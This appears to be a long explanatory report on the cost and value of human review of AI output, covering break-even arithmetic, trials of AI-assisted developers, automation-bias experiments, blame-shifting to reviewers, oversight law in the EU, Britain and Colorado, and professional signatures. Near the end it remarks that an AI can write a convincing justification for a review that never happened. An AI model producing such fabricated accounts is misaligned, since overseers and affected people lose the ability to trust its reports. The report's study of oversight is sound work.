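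Suppose a handler's time costs $1 a minute, 2% of handwritten reports are wrong, and each wrong report that goes out costs $2,000. In the first case above, 6% of the AI reports are still wrong after the check, so an AI report costs an average of $28.40 in time plus $120 in errors, or $148.40. A handwritten report costs $60 in time plus $40 in errors, or $100, so the AI report is more expensive even though it saves about half an hour. The two methods would cost the same if each wrong report cost $790.

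A slower check could reverse this result. If reviewers spent 40 minutes on each report and caught 95% of the errors, only 1% of reports would go out with errors, and the average cost would be $71.40. When errors are expensive, the best method is usually the one that leaves the fewest, even if it takes longer.

When losses are small, checking may cost more than it saves. Catching an error replaces a loss of L with a repair costing R, so checking saves money only if C < e·s·(L − R). For the 20-minute check, L must be more than about $203. If the insurer has only these three options, it should release the reports unread when L is below $203, use the 20-minute check when L is between $203 and $790, and write the reports by hand when L is higher.

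The same arithmetic applies to choosing a model. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) warns that a cheaper model may need more attempts and more human review. OpenAI has an interest in selling its more expensive models, but the warning is sensible. In the first case, a model that gets 25% of reports wrong instead of 20% may save 50 cents per report, but it adds $2.10 in repairs, not counting the errors that the review misses.

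### What makes a check cheap or expensive

A check takes little effort when the reviewer can confirm the answer without repeating the work that produced it. For example, Gəruslu (2026) notes in *Human Oversight and Overload* that an engineer can quickly check a test that a payment function rejects unsupported currencies. Checking a shopping site's whole backend takes longer because the engineer has to read a lot of code and work out how the parts interact. Gəruslu argues that review effort grows faster than the size and vagueness of the request. The evidence comes mostly from practitioners' blogs and posts, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement.

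Running a test takes almost no human time, but code that passes may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so newer agents, or agents given feedback, might do better. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had also found that, on 18 real tasks, agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without further changes.

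Checking also takes little effort when the output cites a source the checker can look up, such as the number of an exclusion clause, or when mistakes are easy to see, such as a button in the wrong place on a web page.

Missing facts take a lot of effort to catch. To notice that the AI left out an earlier claim for the same kitchen, the handler has to search the file, which is much of the work of writing the report. Hidden assumptions are also hard to catch. If the AI priced the kitchen cabinets as chipboard without saying so, the total will add up correctly and still be wrong. To judge whether a settlement is fair, the reviewer has to weigh the same facts as the author, so checking may save little more than the time spent typing.

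Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks down the work of checking a scientific paper. A reviewer has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims. They also have to judge whether the methods suit the question and keep track of the limitations. Reviewers can often form a first impression of whether a result is new or important from the abstract and their knowledge of the field, but checking that it is valid usually takes longer because they have to follow the whole argument.

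Ma blames much of the effort of checking on prose. Authors know which claims depend on which evidence, but they write a paper as a continuous story that leaves many of these links implicit, so every reader who checks it has to reconstruct them. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a map of how the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions connect. If a blueprint took the author five hours and saved each of 30 careful readers 20 minutes, it would save five hours overall. Ma offers an argument and a prototype, but no measurements of the time saved. An AI could also write a tidy blueprint with false links, so readers would still have to check that each piece of evidence supports its claim.

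### Estimates from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compares the time professionals take to do a task with the time experts take to assess an AI model's version. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, they reported that the work took an average of 404 minutes by hand. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, and they preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time.

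Without any review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, who took an average of 404 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that an expert reviews GPT-5's work and does the task by hand unless the AI's version is better than a human's. Generation takes about 4.5 minutes and review takes 109. The expert has to redo 61% of the tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes (0.61 × 404) and brings the total to 360. GPT-5 is then only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand, or 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons with human work, so trying it once and redoing its failures took longer than working by hand.

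These are calculations by a company that sells the models, not a trial of people using them at work. They may still understate the savings from GPT-5, because they count every version that was worse than the human one as a failure. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing versions most often rated them acceptable but not as good, and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those, using GPT-5 would be about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand. However, the graders could compare the AI's version with a human one, which someone using AI to avoid doing the task wouldn't have.

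The calculation also leaves out losses from mistakes that reviewers miss. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or about 1.8% of all its work, as catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed 30% of these and professionals never made such mistakes, the losses would outweigh the 44 minutes saved per task with a single attempt if each missed mistake did damage worth more than about 134 hours of work.

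GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably win more often. But if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each task, even a perfect AI could make the work at most about 3.7 times as fast (404/109). To speed it up more than that, people would have to review faster or leave some of the work unread.

### Developers with and without AI

A trial can also measure the time people lose on AI output they throw away. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task.

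Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten tasks by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If those recordings are typical, this work explains only part of the slowdown, because the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI even if it had taken no time. Developers also wrote prompts and waited for responses, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One reported wasting at least an hour on AI code before discarding it all. The developers knew the projects so well that working by hand was unusually quick for them, and the AI lacked much of what they knew, such as which odd-looking lines an older version still needed.

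Developers' reports of how they checked AI code are less reliable than the recordings. Of the developers, 75% said they read every line, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The true time savings were therefore probably larger.

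An outside analysis of the same data suggests that the size of the effect depends on the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Surveys give much larger figures. METR (2026) reported that participants in its survey estimated a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. AI tools had improved since the trials, so some of the difference may be real. But the developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. An employer deciding whether AI saves time should measure it on randomly chosen tasks rather than rely on workers' estimates.

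### Science and law

Much of the evidence on checking time in science comes from surveys. In one survey cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time also said they spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If those reports are accurate, checking reduces the benefit for many scientists but doesn't cancel it. The survey doesn't measure whether they check enough. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI tools for each stage of research, concludes that AI is better at producing papers, figures and ideas than at verifying them. Scientists therefore can't yet hand most of the checking to the same tools.

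In law, the time needed for checking depends heavily on what the lawyer checks. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that the cases exist might take two minutes each, or 40 minutes in total. Reading them closely enough to confirm that they support the argument might take 20 minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total, and a lawyer who already knew the field might have written that part of the brief faster without AI. A lawyer who does only the first check will catch invented cases but miss real ones that the AI has misdescribed.

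Those times are only illustrative. The study of default judgments described earlier shows that AI can make legal reviewers more accurate, and Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis gives an error rate for document review. But a law firm also needs to know how long its lawyers take with and without AI. It could find out with a trial like METR's, by randomly allowing AI on some briefs and recording all the hours, including those spent on corrections after filing.

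### When output grows faster than reviewers' time

The break-even formula covers one item at a time, but faster generation also increases the number of items to check. Suppose a colleague takes 20 minutes to review the code an engineer writes in a day. If AI lets the engineer produce ten times as much, the review takes over three hours at the same pace. The colleague then has to spend that time, read faster, read less of the code, or rely on automated review.

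Output per engineer seems to be growing at OpenAI. Epoch AI studied 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how many hours of work each day's contributions represented. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7.3% in late 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that this isn't causal evidence that AI made the contributors faster, but someone has to review the extra code whatever the cause.

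Scientific journals face a similar problem and have less control over how many papers they receive. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. If submissions grew by 20% a year and reviewers' total hours stayed the same, the time available to review each paper would halve in less than four years.

Achim also cites data from a large submission system in which the number of review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about as many reviews as before, so the figures fit a roughly constant supply of reviews better than a shrinking one.

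Achim models mathematically how the supply of reviewing could shrink. In the model, an editor can't observe a paper's quality directly but can see its scope, meaning how much it attempts. Broad papers take weaker researchers more effort to produce, so scope helps the editor decide which papers deserve close review. When AI makes broad papers easier to produce, the editor must either tell researchers apart by demanding even broader papers, which take longer to review, or treat strong and weak papers more alike. Either way, each hour of reviewing establishes less new knowledge. Reviewers in this model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they give fewer hours.

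Past a certain point, cheaper research therefore stops adding to verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This result depends on the editor being unable to see quality. If the editor could see it, cheaper research would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it. The model doesn't show that science has reached this point, and some reviewers may volunteer for other reasons, such as loyalty to a journal.

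The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 284,486 submissions in 2025, 14.3% more than the year before, according to Achim. In October 2025, its computer science section began requiring survey articles, which summarise earlier research, to pass peer review before submission. Ma reports that arXiv did this because generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The rule moves the checking of these articles to journals and conferences but doesn't reduce it.

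An insurer has more control than a journal or a preprint server because it decides how many reports the AI writes. If reviewers have 20 minutes per report and the number of reports doubles, the insurer can either hire more reviewers or cut the time to 10 minutes and measure how the detection rate, s, changes. It shouldn't combine the old detection rate with the new checking time in one calculation.

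### Do people check more when checking is easier?

Making answers easier to check can also raise s, because people may stop accepting them without testing them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied this in five maze experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants chose the correct exit from four, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall, so participants could detect the mistake by following the line instead of solving the maze.

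In the first experiment, people without the drawn path accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on the hardest ones, people who had it accepted a smaller share of the wrong suggestions. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow or when they earned more for a correct answer. This suggests that accepting an AI's answer is partly a choice about effort, and that employers can change that choice.

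The mazes suited explanations unusually well, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An AI's written argument for a wrong insurance decision may contain no visible mistake. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI, because they don't let people verify the answer.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles, a task similar to some legal document work. They randomly assigned 162 members of the public to see the full article, the three most relevant passages, or another AI's explanation of the answer. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

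| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The AI explanations saved the most time but cut the detection rate by almost half. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because accepting nearly every answer was right for the 70% that were correct.

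The passages saved time without lowering the detection rate, but people who used them rejected more correct answers. They may have been more suspicious because three passages didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. Professionals who know the documents might use all three aids differently.

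Even when people have good tools, they may not use them well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but some still relied too much on the chatbot. Some tried to check an answer by asking the same chatbot again.

The insurer could show its handlers the relevant policy passages beside each statement in the AI's report. If the handlers responded like the participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment, this would save about 21 minutes per 100 statements. But if 5% of the statements were wrong, the handlers would also reject an extra six or seven correct ones per 100. Resolving these would cancel the saving if each took more than about three minutes. A link from each passage to the full policy might let handlers resolve most of them faster.

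## Who answers for the output, and what does a signature prove?

Suppose the insurer refuses to pay for the flooded kitchen because its AI wrote a report wrongly claiming that the policy excludes burst pipes, and a claims handler signed it. The homeowner may want the handler to bear the consequences, to explain where the report's conclusion came from, or to say why they didn't stop the report. These are different kinds of accountability, and a signature guarantees only that the signer bears the consequences.

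### Liability, explanation and control

A person is liable if a court, a professional body or an employer can make them bear the consequences of an error. A signature usually helps establish liability because it identifies someone who accepted the report. The insurer would normally pay the homeowner, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. The handler could still lose their job.

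To explain the report, a handler needs to have read the policy. They can then point to the clause and say why it seemed to apply, instead of only repeating the AI's argument.

The handler could have prevented the error only with enough time, access to the policy, the knowledge to spot the mistake and the authority to refuse. The EDPS gives an example of people who lacked that authority. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

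A signature is weak evidence that the signer could explain the report or prevent its errors. Suppose half of the insurer's reports go to handlers who catch 70% of serious errors, and the other half go to handlers who sign everything unread. If 5% of the AI's reports contain a serious error, then 1.5% of the reports signed by the first group still contain one, compared with 5% for the second group. A homeowner who sees only the signature can't tell which group signed, so they should put the chance of a serious error at 3.25%. They could make a much better estimate if they knew whether the handler had opened the policy.

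### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Many early accounts nonetheless blamed the operators.

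Elish's cases show how people can blame the wrong person, but not how often they do. In an experiment by Awad and colleagues (2020), participants read about crashes in which both an automated car and its human driver had made mistakes, and they blamed the driver more. This suggests that the tendency to blame the human isn't limited to companies protecting themselves.

Blame can also move back to the manufacturer. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, some people blamed the pilots. But the EDPS notes that an automated system had pushed the planes' noses down unexpectedly, and the pilots had too little information and training to override it reliably. Boeing later agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge in the United States. It helped that investigators had flight recordings and design documents, which a claims handler accused of carelessness probably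 wouldn't have.

A fair test of the handler is whether a careful, competent person would have caught the error with the same time, information and authority. If the insurer allowed two minutes per report, such a person may well have missed it too, and the manager who set the quota deserves more of the blame. If the handler had 15 minutes and the full file but signed without opening it, they deserve much of the blame.

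### Does required oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, but that the policies still give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems. An agency that couldn't justify letting an algorithm decide who receives benefits might use it to advise an official instead. The agency can then blame the official for following bad advice.

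Green would require the agency to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system instead of those who have to supervise it.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe their experiment, which supports part of this argument. They had 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another human. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that almost matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

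When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. Their adjustments reduced accuracy, though for estimates from the model the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

The students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less. A person who is supposed to catch serious errors should do the opposite.

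The option to intervene therefore made people more willing to use the model but didn't improve the results. The students, however, had little information beyond a short profile, whereas a claims handler can open the policy. If an algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces, giving humans a role could reduce errors overall by persuading others to accept the algorithm, even if those humans contribute nothing. But the same reassurance can also persuade people to accept a bad algorithm.

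### What human sign-off can still do

Someone who disagrees with a decision needs a person who can consider new facts and change the outcome. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a property company that refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system predicts that the tenant won't pay. The system counted rental violations, but its data didn't show that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the system with the same data would give the same answer, so a person has to read the tenant's evidence.

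Accountability can also give reviewers a reason to take care. Suppose careful reading costs a handler c, for example in a lost productivity bonus, and raises their detection rate by Δs. If an escaped error has a probability q of coming to light and being traced back to the handler, who then pays a penalty P, careful reading pays off for the handler when

c < e × Δs × q × P

Suppose the cost is $15, the error rate is 5% and s rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The penalty then has to exceed $500 if every escaped error comes to light, or $10,000 if only 5% do. An insurer could therefore improve the incentive by making it easier to complain, without raising the penalties for its staff.

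Penalties can also distort reviewers' decisions. If the insurer punishes only missed errors, handlers may reject a lot of good work to be safe. The EDPS describes the opposite problem, in which people hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. Penalties also don't help if handlers can't recognise the error, however carefully they read.

People may value a chance to be heard even when it doesn't improve accuracy. But the appeal has to go to someone independent. The Cigna patient's first appeal went to another company doctor, who rejected it.

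These arguments mostly support having a person hear complaints after a decision. They give less support to having someone approve every decision beforehand, which Green criticises. An insurer could reasonably spend less on routine signatures and more on appeals, provided it also looks for errors that nobody complains about.

### Oversight law in Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems (deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

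These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties begin in August 2028. Article 14 may never apply to the kitchen reports, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

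Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the provider doesn't decide how many reports a handler must approve each day. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, which is another reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

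Laux and Ruschemeier add that a regulator would struggle to prove automation bias in a particular case, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have concluded. Tests with planted errors could partly solve this, since the right answer is known in advance. A regulator could ask for the test results instead of reconstructing what one overseer was thinking.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

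Under this wording, a company may avoid the restriction by involving a person, which gives it a reason to add a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality. By this demanding standard, even a conscientious full check isn't meaningful if the reviewers make as many reports worse as they make better. The EDPS also recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The briefing doesn't interpret the law, though, so a company can't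 assume that a court would apply the same standard.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it alongside other relevant factors. These conditions would exclude a reviewer who approves everything without checking, but a reviewer could meet them and still miss most of the errors.

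### Colorado's presumption

Colorado goes further by requiring companies to produce evidence about the review. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance.

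The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the company reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise.

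In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the person at the top of a ranked list.

This is a better test than asking whether a human made the final decision, but evidence of a careful review doesn't show that the score had no effect. The manager may have read the work samples differently after seeing the score. An employer could produce stronger evidence by having managers record their own assessments before they see the scores.

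Companies can also cite decisions that went against the system's output. This evidence has the same weakness as an override rate, since a manager could reject a few recommendations at random. None of these laws expressly requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

California and Colorado treat human involvement differently in rules that take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* that California's rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law can also cover a system that only assists a human.

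The boundary could affect how the insurer designs its reports. Colorado's law exempts systems that organise or summarise information for human review without producing a recommendation or similar inference. An AI that lists the photographs and repair bills might qualify, but one that concludes the policy excludes the damage probably wouldn't. A summary can also mislead a handler, though, for example by leaving out the mould.

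A company has 30 days after a decision that harms someone to explain the system's role, according to Staney. Under the August draft of the rules, a company that couldn't explain how the system influenced the decision would not comply. The draft also required the company to describe the role of any human reviewers. A handler's signature wouldn't satisfy either requirement.

The person can also request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) explains that the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Staney reports that AI may not assist in the review.

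Even a review of this kind can be narrow. In another example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a shop's system refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. The review shows that the system followed the rule, but not that the threshold was sensible.

The rules were not yet final in early December 2026, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

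### What lawyers, engineers and authors promise

Some professions define more precisely what a signature means. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. They also certify, on the same basis, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. Signing a brief that cites invented cases generally breaks the rule if nobody looked them up, but an honest mistake after a reasonable inquiry may not, because the lawyer doesn't guarantee that the document is correct.

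If a court finds that a lawyer's signed filing violated Rule 11, it must normally hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible. This gives the firm a reason to make sure its lawyers have time to check what they sign.

An engineer's seal is stronger evidence of how the work was done. Under the code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers may sign only plans that they prepared or that were prepared under their direction and control. So even a careful reading of a finished AI design may not be enough. The engineer would need to direct the work, for example by setting the loads and assumptions and choosing between options. Whether instructing an AI counts as direction and control will probably depend on the details.

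A seal can make an engineer liable for work they didn't personally check, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a critical connection, and an engineer had sealed the drawings although nobody had calculated whether it would hold. Missouri revoked his licence and the project engineer's. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects* (1988), an appeals court upheld the decision, rejecting the argument that the engineer who sealed the drawings couldn't be responsible for his colleague's failures.

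The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Being accountable includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about any part of it. The committee says chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. A human who used one remains responsible for what it wrote.

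### Credit for AI proofs

Mathematicians disagree about whether the same rule should apply to them. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

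Part of the disagreement arises because authorship is used both to give credit and to identify who is answerable. If Claude found the main idea of a proof, not crediting Claude gives readers a false account of where the idea came from. But if Claude is the only named author, readers have nobody who can correct the paper or face consequences for a misleading claim. A company can do both, although it may not be able to explain the proof. A paper could solve this by describing the AI's contribution and separately naming a person or organisation that answers for the text.

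A proof checker makes the signature less important for correctness, because a checked proof is equally valid whoever signs it. But people still have to answer for the formal statement, and other mathematicians can learn from the argument only if someone who understands it is available.

### Matching responsibility to involvement

It is fair to hold people responsible for what they could have done differently, and the insurer needs records that show what that was. The table applies this principle to the insurer's reports.

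| Involvement | What the person can fairly answer for | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Drawing the sample properly, judging the sampled reports, and releasing the batch | How staff drew the sample, the definition of an error, each verdict, and the AI version |
| Selective check | The reports they read; whoever set the threshold answers for leaving the rest unread | The risk scores, the threshold and the tests behind it, and spot checks of the unread reports |
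| Full check | Errors that a competent reader could have caught in the time allowed | Who read each report, for how long, which files they opened, and what they changed and why |
| Process supervision | The steps they approved, and failures to stop the AI when they had the chance | What the supervisor saw at each approval, the AI's actions, and any attempts to stop it |
| Co-authorship | The whole text, including the parts the AI wrote | Drafts, instructions to the AI, sources, and the author's reasons for the main conclusions |

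The insurer answers for the kind of human involvement it chooses and for the time, training and authority it gives its handlers. It should record who made those decisions, or investigators are likely to look no further than the handler whose name is on the report. The AI's vendor answers for faults it knew about and didn't disclose, so the insurer should also keep the vendor's instructions and warnings.

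The Colorado Department of Law's August draft has a useful list of records for reviews that people request after an adverse decision. It includes the reviewer's identity, authority and training; the times of the review; the evidence available; the result; and a written justification. According to the law firm Littler, Colorado employers must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision.

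The written justification is the easiest of these to fake. A handler can write one after a complaint arrives, and an AI can write a convincing one for a review that never happened. Automatic logs of when the handler opened the policy and the photographs are better evidence, though they can't show whether the handler understood them.
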